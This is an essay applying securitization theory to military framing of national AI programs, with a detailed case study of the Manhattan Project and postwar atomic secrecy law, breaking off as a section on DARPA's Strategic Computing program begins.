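# Securitization theory and the military framing of national AI programs

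## Securitization theory and the question of whether the words bind

In security studies, securitization is the process by which people come to accept a public issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics, such as secrecy, emergency powers or spending that a legislature would otherwise refuse. Securitization theory is about how this happens and what governments gain from it. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Scholars call them and their colleagues the Copenhagen School because they were based at that city's peace research institute.

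Since the atomic bomb, governments have defended technology programs by citing the need to be militarily ahead of a rival. The most ambitious recent subject of this superiority rhetoric is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. An official who says that the country must build AGI before a rival does wants something from the listener, perhaps money or permission to skip a review. Listeners cannot tell from the statement alone whether the program will then do anything different. Talk of military advantage may only help get a budget approved, or it may also end up determining what engineers build, whom the program hires and what is kept from the public.

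### Security as something people do with words

At the end of the Cold War, security scholars disagreed about what their field should cover. Some wanted to keep it to military force, while others wanted to add poverty, pollution and migration. According to *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, Wæver thought both camps wrongly assumed that security problems exist before anyone talks about them and that more security is always better. He argued against both assumptions in a 1989 working paper, *Security, The Speech Act*.

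In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver asked what makes something a security problem. He took his answer from J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher who studied sentences that perform an act instead of describing one. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence" has made an offer, and nobody would ask whether the sentence is true. On Wæver's account, a state representative who calls a development a matter of security does something similar, moving it into a special category and claiming a right to use whatever means will block it.

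Threats can still be real. Wæver himself points out that a state invaded by a foreign army needs an army of its own, not just words. He studies how speakers move from a danger to a claim of special rights, and such claims do not closely match the size of the danger. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, compares road deaths with terrorism. Traffic kills far more people each year, but since September 2001 governments have cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance and suspended rights.

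Wæver also defined security problems narrowly, as those that could end the state as a sovereign unit and so make every other political question pointless. That is the case for dealing with them first. This narrow definition also made him uneasy about extending the label to the environment, which he thought would bring along the habits of military defence and put the state in charge. Security as a field grew up around contests of will, in which one state tries to override another, and pollution has no will. Military competition over a technology sets one government's will against another's, so it fits the classical pattern far better than most of the subjects to which scholars have applied the theory.

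### The parts of a securitizing move

A securitizing move is a statement that presents something as an existential threat. The person or body that makes it is the securitizing actor. The referent object is what the actor says must be protected from the threat, usually a state, though it can be "the free world" or humanity. The audience is whoever must accept the extraordinary measures, such as a legislature, a court, an agency or the public. These measures break or suspend ordinary rules, for instance by waiving procedures, compelling firms or spending without review. A move becomes securitization only if the relevant audience accepts it.

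Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde place every issue on a scale. Non-politicized issues lie outside the state's concern, and few people argue about them. Politicized issues are part of ordinary policy, so governments decide on them and fund them, and opponents can object. Securitized issues are handled outside the ordinary rules. A large defence budget that a legislature passes after open hearings is therefore politicized rather than securitized, however frightening the speeches were. Desecuritization moves an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics, and the three authors prefer it in the long run. Baele and Thomson trace that preference to worries about escalation between states and about democracy, since emergency talk narrows the room for dissent.

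The 1998 book names three facilitating conditions that make an audience more likely to accept a security claim, and Stritzel (2007) treats them as one of the theory's two foundations. First, the claim should follow a recognisable plot, with a mortal danger, a point of no return and a way out. Second, the speaker needs standing, because listeners give a defence minister's warning more weight than a stranger's. Third, it helps if the alleged danger has a frightening history, as tanks do. A technology race fits the plot almost exactly. The danger is the rival's lead, the point of no return is the day the rival reaches the goal, and the way out is to reach it sooner.

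The Covid-19 pandemic is a useful example because Baele and Thomson identify each part of its securitization. In March 2020 Emmanuel Macron told the French that they were "at war" and that his measures were necessary for their security. He was the securitizing actor, the virus was the threat, the referent objects were the citizens and the cohesion of the nation, and the audience was the French public. Governments that spoke this way imposed curfews and lockdowns that few electorates would have accepted a month earlier. Donald Trump, who had evoked Pearl Harbor, issued an order on 2 April 2020 that put two cabinet secretaries in charge of coordinating the production of medical supplies. Critics in several countries asked for more parliamentary scrutiny. Sweden's leaders mostly avoided the language of war and relied on softer norms.

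Even in a case that Baele and Thomson call textbook, analysts have to infer whether the public accepted the claim. Most accounts would say it did and point to the empty streets, but people also stay at home because they fear a fine, or because they are frightened of the virus and never listened to the speech.

Securitizing moves can also fail, and Wæver thought the possibility of failure was part of their meaning. His example is Eastern Europe, where for decades the communist regimes could declare any unrest a threat to the system and crush it, with allied tanks if necessary. A leader in trouble would fall, and a successor would win back the elite by calling for order. In 1989 nobody in the inner circle wanted to call for order, and the regimes collapsed from the centre outwards. Earlier that year, Wæver had written that a speaker who makes such a move risks some general authority to fend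 off one particular challenge, and loses more than the argument at hand if the bluff fails.

### What secrecy does to the audience

Secrecy has two roles in this scheme. The more obvious is as an extraordinary measure, which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde list alongside conscription, special taxes and limits on rights that the state normally respects. A government that hides a program's budget suspends a rule of disclosure and cites the threat as justification.

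But secrecy, unlike conscription, also limits who can object. Conscripts know that the state has called them up, so they can protest, emigrate or vote against the government. Citizens who have never heard of a classified program cannot object to it, and neither can most legislators. In the Copenhagen sequence, the actor speaks, the audience accepts, and the measure follows. With a secret program, the measure may come first and limit the audience to a few people with clearances, whom the actor may well have chosen.

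A legislature may still vote to fund the program. The vote provides a legal mandate, but only thin acceptance, because the members do not know what they are buying. Lene Hansen, a scholar in the Copenhagen tradition, made a related criticism of the theory's focus on speech. People under threat sometimes cannot speak without increasing their danger, so an analyst who looks only for speeches will miss them. Her cases concerned women at risk of honour killings, a very different setting from weapons laboratories, but her methodological warning applies to both. An absence of protest is not evidence of consent when information has been kept from the people who might protest.

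Secrecy also protects the original claim. Wæver quotes Thomas Hobbes, who held that the sovereign judges both the means of defence and whatever hinders it. When the evidence about a rival is classified, the body that made the securitizing move also decides whether the threat still exists. Outsiders cannot easily correct the claim, and insiders have careers that depend on it.

### Revisions, and the quarrel over success

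The early theory contradicts itself about who decides what counts as a security problem. In 1995 Wæver wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". Three years later he and his co-authors held that an issue is securitized only if the audience accepts it. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), a review of the field, reports Stritzel's judgement that the theory has two nearly independent centres of gravity, the power of the utterance itself and the social process around it. Most later revisions move towards the social process.

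Thierry Balzacq's work, from 2005 onwards, did the most to bring audience and context into securitization theory. He described securitization as an interaction in a particular situation, in which listeners bring their own fears and interests, and he objected to the idea that the word "security" has the same force wherever someone says it. Who gets a hearing also depends on the circumstances. An analyst therefore needs more than a transcript of the speech, and has to ask who was in the room, what they already believed and what the speaker needed from them.

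The Paris School, a loose group around Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, went further and set speeches aside altogether. In their view, much of security consists of routine work by professionals, such as border guards filling in databases, police forces sharing files and officials drafting standards. Over time these people come to treat migration, drugs and terrorism as one connected problem, without any minister having declared an emergency. In her work on law, Tugba Basaran found that governments use banal legislation to create seemingly exceptional places, such as the waiting zones inside airports. If she is right, rule-breaking cannot be the only sign of securitization, because officials sometimes write the exception into the rules. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka also quote Huysmans as saying that technologies such as networks, diagrams and data often come before the political framing and shape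 it. Anyone studying a national computing program should therefore check whether the machines and contracts were already in place when the speeches about survival began.

In a 2012 article on climate politics, Olaf Corry added a distinction between threat and risk to securitization theory. He argued that much of what looked like securitization followed another logic, which he named riskification. A threat has a direct cause, often an enemy, and calls for defence, while a risk lies in conditions that make harm possible, and governments handle it through precaution, regulation and long-term management. Risk-based securitization, in this sense, means treating an issue as a security matter to be managed in this second way, without a named enemy or emergency powers. The distinction matters for AI because one speaker may use the word "security" to warn of a rival's lead and another to warn of unsafe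 systems. Researchers can measure the difference by counting the vocabulary each uses, as some have done for American documents.

Buzan and Wæver extended their theory in 2009 with macrosecuritization, which is securitization whose referent object is larger than a state, up to all of humanity. The Cold War is the standard case. A national government could justify its own rivalries and budgets as defence of the free world, and so could its allies. The remedy depends on which object the speaker picks. If humanity is in danger, the natural remedy is some form of common control, whereas if the free world is in danger, the remedy is to win. Nathan Alexander Sears has studied why attempts at common control fail. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka object that the 2009 version makes the audience even harder to find, since Buzan and Wæver concede that it is very difficult to identify at this scale.

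Scholars still disagree about what counts as a successful securitization, and the same event can be a success under one criterion and a failure under another. Paul Roe distinguished moral support from a formal mandate. Tony Blair won a formal mandate from Parliament for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but he never won the British public's moral support. An analyst who takes the public as the audience has to call this a failed securitization, even though Britain went to war.

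Scholars have proposed several ways around this difficulty. Mark Salter splits the audience into popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations, though he does not explain how the settings connect. Nicole Jackson, in work on trafficking in Central Asia, treated a change of policy as the sign of success. Such a change is easy to observe, but policy changes by degrees, and someone still has to decide how much change is enough. The most usable suggestion in Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka is to look for the enabling audience, the one that empowers someone to act. In Blair's case that was Parliament. For a technology program it could be an appropriations committee, a budget office, or a president whose signature is needed.

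The idea of an enabling audience is also useful outside democracies. Juha Vuori argued that securitization theory works in China if the idea of an audience is adapted, since authoritarian governments also have to protect their legitimacy. Critics have replied that local meanings of security differ too much for a single logic to cover. Either way, an analyst cannot assume that a Chinese planning document and an American budget request are written for comparable audiences.

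The securitization literature has weaknesses that affect any new application. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka note that researchers have mostly studied successes, which makes securitizing moves look more powerful than they probably are. The methods are also poor, and Baele and Thomson observe that researchers rarely explain how they chose the speeches they quote. With enough speeches to choose from, one can find existential language about nearly anything. American scholars have also done little to test the theory on American cases. By Baele and Thomson's count, the European journal *Security Dialogue* had published more than seventy articles on it since 1995, and the American journal *International Security* had published none.

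### Packaging or binding

Once an audience has accepted a securitizing move and funded a program, there are two ways to read the rhetoric that secured the money. On the packaging reading, superiority rhetoric wins money and support but leaves the program's real priorities as they were. Researchers who wanted better computers use the rhetoric to get them, and the military has no further role. On the binding reading, the rhetoric states, or becomes, the aim that decides what the program does, so the people who promised the military superiority have to deliver it.

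Wæver's own chapter supports both. He writes that power holders can always try to securitize an issue to gain control over it. He also describes how security establishments, having lost their main threat when the Cold War ended, took up the environment, migration and drugs, subjects they had earlier regarded with suspicion. They did so partly to stay relevant and to keep their analysts in work. This move to new threats by the same organisations is pretty much what one would expect if threats are packaging.

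In the same chapter, Wæver draws on the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz to make an opposing argument. A state goes to war for a political purpose, but once at war it has to follow the grammar of war, in which the aim is victory. A state that follows other rules fights worse and fails to achieve its political purpose too. Wæver extends this to metaphorical wars, meaning any contest that the parties treat as a test of will. If he is right, an official who presents AI as a race for survival may have started with scientific, commercial or electoral purposes, but winning will still take priority over them. This is a logical argument about how a true contest would behave, and whether a given program is such a contest is a question of fact.

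Austin, in *How To Do Things with Words*, credits the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart with the observation that lawyers distinguish a document's operative clauses, which carry out a transaction such as the transfer of a house, from the rest, which recites the circumstances. On the packaging reading, military superiority belongs to the recitals of a national AI program, which every such document has and which don't lead anyone to build anything, while on the binding reading it belongs to the operative clauses.

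### Why a cynical speaker can still be committed

Austin's account of speech acts shows why the speakers' beliefs do not settle the matter. Even if the official who invoked the rival privately thought the danger exaggerated, the talk may have been more than presentation and may have done harm.

Austin asks what an act such as a promise, a bet or a marriage needs in order to succeed, and gives six conditions in three pairs. A recognised procedure must exist, and the right people must invoke it in the right circumstances. They must carry it out correctly and completely. They should also have the thoughts and intentions that the procedure supposes, and behave accordingly afterwards. If any of the first four conditions fails, the act misfires and is void, as when a ship's purser conducts a wedding in place of the captain. If the procedure is in order but the speaker is insincere, Austin calls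 the result an abuse. The act still takes place, so a man who says "I promise" with no intention of keeping his word has made a promise.

Austin rejects the idea that a promise is an inner, spiritual event that the words only report. He cites Hippolytus, who in Euripides' play says that his tongue swore but his heart did not. Austin says that accepting this defence would give an excuse to every bigamist and to everyone who refuses to pay a lost bet. He sides with the saying that "our word is our bond".

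In the 1989 paper, as Baele and Thomson quote it, Wæver calls the securitizing act "a threat but also a kind of promise". The actor in effect promises to stop a danger if given certain powers. An actor who makes this promise insincerely commits what Austin calls an abuse, but has still made the promise. Austin also notes that a bet generally needs a taker, and the Copenhagen School similarly holds that a securitizing move succeeds only if its audience accepts it. An insincere official with a willing legislature has therefore done more than a sincere one whom everybody ignores.

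The argument shows only that the speaker has taken on a commitment, a limit its supporters tend to overlook. Politicians often break promises, and nothing in the argument shows that the speaker will honour this one or that anyone will enforce it. Austin treats breach as another kind of abuse, in which the promise was real but the speaker failed to keep it. So a theorist cannot deduce from the nature of speech acts that superiority rhetoric will steer a program, only that a speaker's private cynicism does not prove it won't.

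The defender of packaging has a better reply, which concerns the listeners. Austin grants that words must be spoken seriously and so as to be taken seriously, which is why an actor who says "I do" on stage does not get married. Imagine a budget hearing in which the official, the committee and the contractors all know that the paragraph about the rival is a formality. Perhaps nobody in that room has promised anything about the rival. This seems to me the hardest case for the binding reading, except that hearings have transcripts. Newly hired staff read them, and so do officials in the rival's capital, who don't know the paragraph was a formality and may plan as if every word was meant.

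### Four tests

Neither the speaker's sincerity nor the wording can show which of the two readings is correct, so the evidence has to come from what people did around a program. Four tests provide that evidence, and they apply to a wartime weapons project as well as to a strategy memo.

To assess acceptance, an analyst establishes who had to agree and whether they did. The audience that matters is the enabling one, which may be a committee of a dozen people. Public enthusiasm is worth recording separately, as Roe did for Iraq, because a program can have a mandate or public enthusiasm, either one without the other. If a program was secret, silence is not evidence either way. Acceptance shows only that a move succeeded, which is compatible with both readings.

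To establish an exception, the analyst should identify the specific rule or disclosure that the government set aside, such as a competition for contracts that never took place, a budget line that nobody published, or a review that an agency skipped. If the government set nothing aside, the issue is only politicized, whatever the tone of the speeches. This test requires care because a legislature can write an exemption into ordinary law, as Basaran's airports show, and the analyst then has to compare the new law with the rules that applied before it.

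In judging allocation, where the money and staff went is more telling than the size of the total, because both readings predict a bigger total. When Barack Obama declared the Ebola epidemic a national security priority in September 2014, he announced a military command centre in Liberia under an army general, so work went to the military, as the security label implied. Stefan Elbe had warned that treating HIV/AIDS as a security issue could similarly shift work from civil society to military and intelligence organisations. If a program promoted as a route to military superiority spends its money on the same laboratories and problems as before, the military language is better described as packaging.

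The persistence test is whether a program's priorities changed when the threat or the wording changed. It does the most to distinguish the readings, but it is also the easiest to misread. If the rival collapses and the program carries on exactly as before, the rhetoric may never have steered it. Or the rhetoric may have steered it early on, creating offices and contracts that remained after the reason for them was gone. Telling these apart requires knowing the program's priorities before anyone mentioned the rival. If they were the same then, the rhetoric only changed how the program was presented. If the rhetoric changed them and the change lasted, the words did bind, and for longer than the threat existed. This comparison takes years of records, so nobody can yet make it for a program only a few months old.

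## Atomic energy, 1942 to 1946

Advocates of a national AGI project most often cite the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, as their precedent. The Army ran it from 1942 until the end of 1946. Securitization theory is about persuasion and does not fit the project well, because almost nobody outside the project heard an argument for it until it had succeeded. Harry Truman told the public about the bomb on 6 August 1945, after an American crew had dropped one on Hiroshima, and said in the same statement that the project had cost two billion dollars.

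### A warning for very few listeners

Scientists made a securitizing move, but in private. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared that Germany would turn fission, the newly discovered splitting of uranium atoms, into a weapon. He asked other physicists to stop publishing on it, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. Szilard then helped draft a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. It warned that a new kind of bomb was conceivable and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Roosevelt was the only audience for this warning, and he responded by setting up a small committee.

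Within a year officials imposed the limits on publication that Szilard's colleagues had refused. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who organised wartime research for Roosevelt, blocked further articles on uranium and barred foreign-born scientists from the committee, according to the Nuclear Museum. He did this in 1940, while the United States was still at peace, and the ban on foreign-born scientists excluded refugees like those who had raised the alarm.

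The audience for later decisions was hardly any larger. On 16 December 1941, nine days after Pearl Harbor, Vice-President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Bush met as the Top Policy Group, to which General George Marshall and the chemist James Conant also belonged. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the government released in August 1945, Smyth cautions that the papers of that period are a poor guide to what these men were thinking, because for security reasons they often left plutonium, and even the bomb itself, out of the written record. A search of those papers may therefore find little existential language, even though the program was one of the most expensive of the war.

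Secrecy also helped decide who would run the work. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the need for security favoured one of the armed forces, and that the Army's Corps of Engineers was the obvious choice because it could build large plants. The project spent roughly $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. More than four-fifths of that went to the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the explosive material, and about 4 percent went to the Los Alamos laboratory. On the allocation test, physicists were clearly not using a military label to pay for research they already wanted to do, because most of the money went to a new industry that the Army built and whose only wartime customer was the military.

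### How Congress paid for the bomb

In 1944 Congress authorised $800 million for the project through an innocuous clause, and Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* reports that eight legislators knew what the money was for. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, congressional leaders buried the money in appropriations bills and told other members that it was part of the war effort and not to be questioned. One senator, Harry Truman, asked about the unexplained spending, but Stimson persuaded him to drop the inquiry.

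Patterson (1945), a memorandum by the under secretary of war, traces the atomic project's money to the Corps of Engineers' appropriations and to a fund called "Expediting Production" that Patterson himself supervised. When the War Department needed more, its witnesses told a House subcommittee in secret session that the large sums were necessary for a project they described only in general terms. Marshall and Patterson both testified off the record. Patterson also remarked that members of Congress had heard a good deal from their constituents about the project, which employed more than a hundred thousand people.

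To fit this case, a defender of securitization theory can limit the enabling audience to Roosevelt, the policy group and a few congressional leaders. They heard that Germany might get the bomb first, and they agreed to fund the work. But the theory requires an audience because listeners can refuse, as Joliot did. Bush and Stimson sat in the group that judged the claim and then took it to everyone else, and the legislators had no way to check it. Counting this as acceptance would reduce the theory to a description of officials agreeing with one another.

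The war better explains why the rest of Congress went along. Congress had declared war in December 1941, and from then on its members accepted almost any expense that the War Department called necessary. The bomb needed no separate securitizing move on the House floor because it was part of an emergency that the country had already accepted. Advocates of a peacetime program, by contrast, have to win the argument in public or tie the program to some wider emergency.

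Secrecy kept the project hidden from Congress more effectively than from the Soviet Union. Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports on Allied bomb research for years by April 1945, when Vice President Truman succeeded Roosevelt and got his first proper briefing. Aftergood (2014), drawing on a declassified volume of the project's official history, counts more than 1,500 leak investigations.

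### After the German threat had gone

In late November 1944 Alsos, an Allied intelligence mission that followed the armies into Europe, reached Strasbourg and found the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. Fear of a German bomb had started the program, and this evidence that the fear was unfounded came about eight months before the first test explosion.

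Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, heard around then that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he left. Accounts usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay he recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the theory was right. Others expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, or worried about their careers.

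Rotblat also recalled that General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, said at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This is one man's memory after four decades. Groves did testify in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge, though he was speaking at a Cold War security hearing, where saying so did him no harm. Neither statement shows what drove the program in 1944, but together they suggest that it had at least one powerful member whose support for it had never depended on the German threat.

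The most telling dissent came from Chicago, where project scientists had finished most of their work. A committee under James Franck, with Szilard as a member, reported in June 1945 that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and wreck the chance of international control. It proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied that no demonstration seemed likely to end the war. In July Szilard circulated a petition stating that Germany's defeat had removed the danger of atomic attack. He was withdrawing the securitizing move he had originally made, but the program continued without his support. The government kept both documents secret, so the dissent reached an audience as small as the one that had approved the bomb.

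One reason to continue was the war with Japan, against which Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed as early as September 1944 that they might use the bomb. Another was the need to justify the project's spending, which secrecy had only postponed. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that Congress would investigate the project relentlessly if it failed. A working bomb would be by far the best justification for the money spent.

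Before 1939 no American laboratory was trying to build an atomic bomb. Alarm over Germany changed that, and the work continued after the alarm had passed, which favours the binding reading. People stayed committed to the bomb while the reason for having one moved from Germany to Japan and then to the Soviet Union, and the factories went on making the same material. The evidence from 1944 and 1945 is hard to interpret because the country was at war throughout. The months after Japan's surrender are a better test, and they show a weaker effect. Many scientists went home, production faltered, and by the middle of 1946 the United States had only about nine bombs. The program survived the loss of every wartime enemy, but it lost its urgency until officials had settled on a new enemy.

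### Wartime secrecy becomes law

In August 1945 Truman announced that the government would not yet disclose how it made the bomb, and that he would ask Congress to set up a commission to control atomic power. The debate that followed was mostly about who should be in charge. The War Department backed a bill that gave the armed forces a large role, scientists lobbied against it, and Senator Brien McMahon proposed a civilian alternative. His draft of December 1945 had a section on the dissemination of information. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had reached atomic research. When Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August, the section was titled "Control of Information".

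The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material for power, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. Such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, without an official having to classify it as with other documents. Lawyers came to call it "born secret". The maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States was death. The Act also stopped the exchange of information on industrial uses with other countries, including Britain, a wartime partner in the project, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

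The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred control from the Army to five civilian commissioners, as the scientists had wanted. This looks like desecuritization if one looks only at who ran the program, but the Act also turned a set of wartime security orders into permanent peacetime law. Basaran found the same pattern in airport waiting zones. Most members of Congress had known nothing about the bomb during the war, and Congress had now openly voted for a law that would continue to limit what they knew.

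When Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to let private companies into nuclear power, it kept the Restricted Data category. In 1979 the government used the law to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, and dropped the case only after others had published similar material. Aftergood regards the Manhattan Project as the template for later secret programs, with their hidden budgets, cover stories and minimal notice to Congress.

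### The offer to share control

In the same months, the United States was also calling for international control of atomic energy. It did so in a joint declaration with Britain and Canada in November 1945, and the Soviet Union joined a similar call in Moscow a month later. Scheinman, a scholar of the International Atomic Energy Agency, attributes these calls to a recognition that no country could keep a monopoly for long.

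In March 1946, a group under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, published a plan. The group thought inspection alone would fail, because a country could make fuel for power stations and then divert it to bombs. It proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors would then not have to guess what a national plant was for, because any country running a dangerous plant would be in violation.

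Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, quotes his opening statement that the delegates had come to make "a choice between the quick and the dead". The speech is a clear example of macrosecuritization, with humanity as the referent object and a surrender of sovereignty as the proposed solution. Baruch had added automatic punishment for violators, which no country could veto. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries ban and destroy the weapons first. In July the American navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland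 abstaining, but the plan was never put into effect.

Historians give overlapping explanations for the plan's failure. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021) describes the early postwar years as a rare period when influential people seriously discussed giving up a monopoly, and attributes the failure to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic manoeuvring. Other analysts stress the Soviet view that the plan would cement American dominance. The Soviets had grounds for this view, because the Americans would have given up their bombs only once the controls were working, while everyone else would have had to forgo building any from the start. Even after disarming, the Americans would still have known how to make them.

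### Sears and macrosecuritization failure

Nathan Sears made this episode the first of three detailed case studies in his dissertation on why states fail to act against threats to humanity. The other two are the Biological Weapons Convention, from 1968 to 1972, and AI, from 2014 onwards. He defended the dissertation at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier 2023), though scholars cite it as 2023.

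Sears studies what he calls macrosecuritization failure. This happens when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and calls for extraordinary action to survive it, but states do too little to remove or reduce the danger. His ten cases are the three above, nuclear proliferation, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, the climate emergency and the loss of biodiversity. Four count as at least partly successful: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, non-proliferation and biological weapons.

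In his dissertation abstract, reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears argues that the success of macrosecuritization depends on whether the great powers reach a consensus or remain rivals, because no world body can speak for humanity with authority. Inside each government, the view that the technology threatens everyone competes with the view that a rival threatens the nation. Which view prevails depends on how stable the distribution of power is, which domestic groups influence the government, and what leaders believe about the threat. Macrosecuritization fails when leaders fear "the Other" more than they fear the danger to all.

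All three conditions were unfavorable in 1946. The war had just overturned the distribution of power, and officials who wanted to keep the atomic monopoly had better access than the Chicago scientists. On beliefs, *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations* that builds on Sears, reexamines the case of the bomb. The author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, says that Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. If that is right about Stalin, a better speech by Baruch would not have helped.

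The same summary gives a reason the chance did not return. People cannot agree on how dangerous a technology is when it is first invented, and by the time they agree, armies, budgets and careers depend on it. Leaders also came to believe that the bomb prevented major wars. Each government could accept a small risk of catastrophe during its own term and leave the accumulated risk to its successors.

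Sears's definition of failure includes an inadequate response, so calling a case a failure is not evidence that nationalist language caused the inadequate response. "Great-power consensus" is also uncomfortably close to the outcome it is meant to explain. The successes are open to dispute too, since the Soviet Union expanded a secret biological weapons program after signing the convention. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. They blame policymakers' habit of treating global threats as permanent conditions, which comes from working within a system of sovereign states. They find this habit in the 1940s debates on atomic energy.

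None of the international agreements that partly succeeded required a great power to give up something it thought decisive. Industry could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty banning them. Non-proliferation meant that other countries would forgo bombs that the superpowers kept. Baruch, by contrast, asked Stalin and, eventually, his own government to give up something they thought decisive.

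Lewis-Jones wants states to put the survival of humanity first, but he thinks they will do so only if they see it as part of their own national security. Sears, by contrast, sees the national security narrative as competing with that goal and believes it has to give way. The history of non-proliferation supports Lewis-Jones, since the superpowers agreed to it when each saw an advantage for itself.

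Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the whole aim. They think Sears's earlier work on "existential security" blurs the distinction Corry drew between threats and risks. Risks are everywhere and never end, so a government that treats every risk to humanity as an emergency could justify almost unlimited surveillance. They also doubt that the language of security, which developed within the nation state, can be applied unchanged to the planet. Somebody has to decide what "humanity" is and what protecting it requires, and they fear that this will be a global security elite whose measures will extend the existing hierarchy of states.

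The atomic case is good evidence for this objection. Soviet officials said much the same about Baruch's plan, and the non-proliferation treaty, one of Sears's partial successes, divides the world into five recognised nuclear powers and everyone else. But a plan that favoured the United States has to be compared with the alternative in 1946, an arms race between the same few states. That race left weaker countries with no more say and in much more danger.

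### What the analogy can carry

Comparisons between AI and the bomb have become routine in Washington. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and in November 2025 Donald Trump invoked the same precedent in his order for the Genesis Mission, a federal program for AI in science. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She does find one useful, between an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies, who can decide more or less alone to release systems that might eventually harm millions. In both cases people object to one person having so much power.

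Even here the resemblance is partial, as Gibbons says. A nuclear launch kills directly and within the hour, while a released model does harm later, through whoever misuses it. Nuclear weapons also have no equivalent of releasing a powerful capability to the public and letting people improve it. The Army owned the Manhattan Project and could decide who knew about it, whereas private companies now build the leading AI systems and advertise them. A government that wanted to repeat that secrecy would have to impose it on an industry with customers and foreign staff.

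Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, is more favourable to the analogy. The review covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It accepts the usual objections that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that most of these works do not need AI to closely resemble nuclear technology, because they use the nuclear case for its concepts, for warnings about what failed, and as proof that governments once took radical proposals seriously. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

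That is a fair defence of scholarship, though Hatz selected works that already found the nuclear case worth using, so the sample probably included few outright sceptics. It is a much weaker defence of calls for a new Manhattan Project, because they propose copying a policy, and Hatz accepts that direct transfer requires a close similarity that the other uses do not.

Some of the lessons in the review also count against such a project. Toby Ord, one of the researchers Hatz discusses, infers from Soviet spying at Los Alamos that even security of that standard would leave rivals close behind. A country that raced ahead to gain time for safety work might gain very little time. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that secrecy can damage deliberation inside an organisation and the trust that cooperation needs.

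Advocates seldom mention any of this, and one reason may be how the story of the Manhattan Project is usually told. *Narrative and nuclear weapons politics*, an article on what its title calls the "nuclear origin myth", argues that the story has become a creation narrative with political functions of its own, shorthand for big science and collective effort. The story usually ends with the test in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, which leaves out the petition that Szilard circulated the next day and the law that maintained secrecy after the war.

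## DARPA's Strategic Computing program, 1983 to 1993

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a small Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research, ran Strategic Computing from 1983 to 1993 to build intelligent machines. It spent an extra $1 billion on computer research through the program. Congress, which had funded the atomic bomb forty years earlier without knowing what it was buying, had a published plan for Strategic Computing and a list of the military products it could expect. The program's designers disagreed about the purpose of those products, and their drafts, budgets and recollections give a fair idea of whose view prevailed.

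Much of that record comes from *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped paying for. The two historians had fought the agency's contractors over control of their findings, and they never got full access to DARPA's files.

### Two ideas of the program

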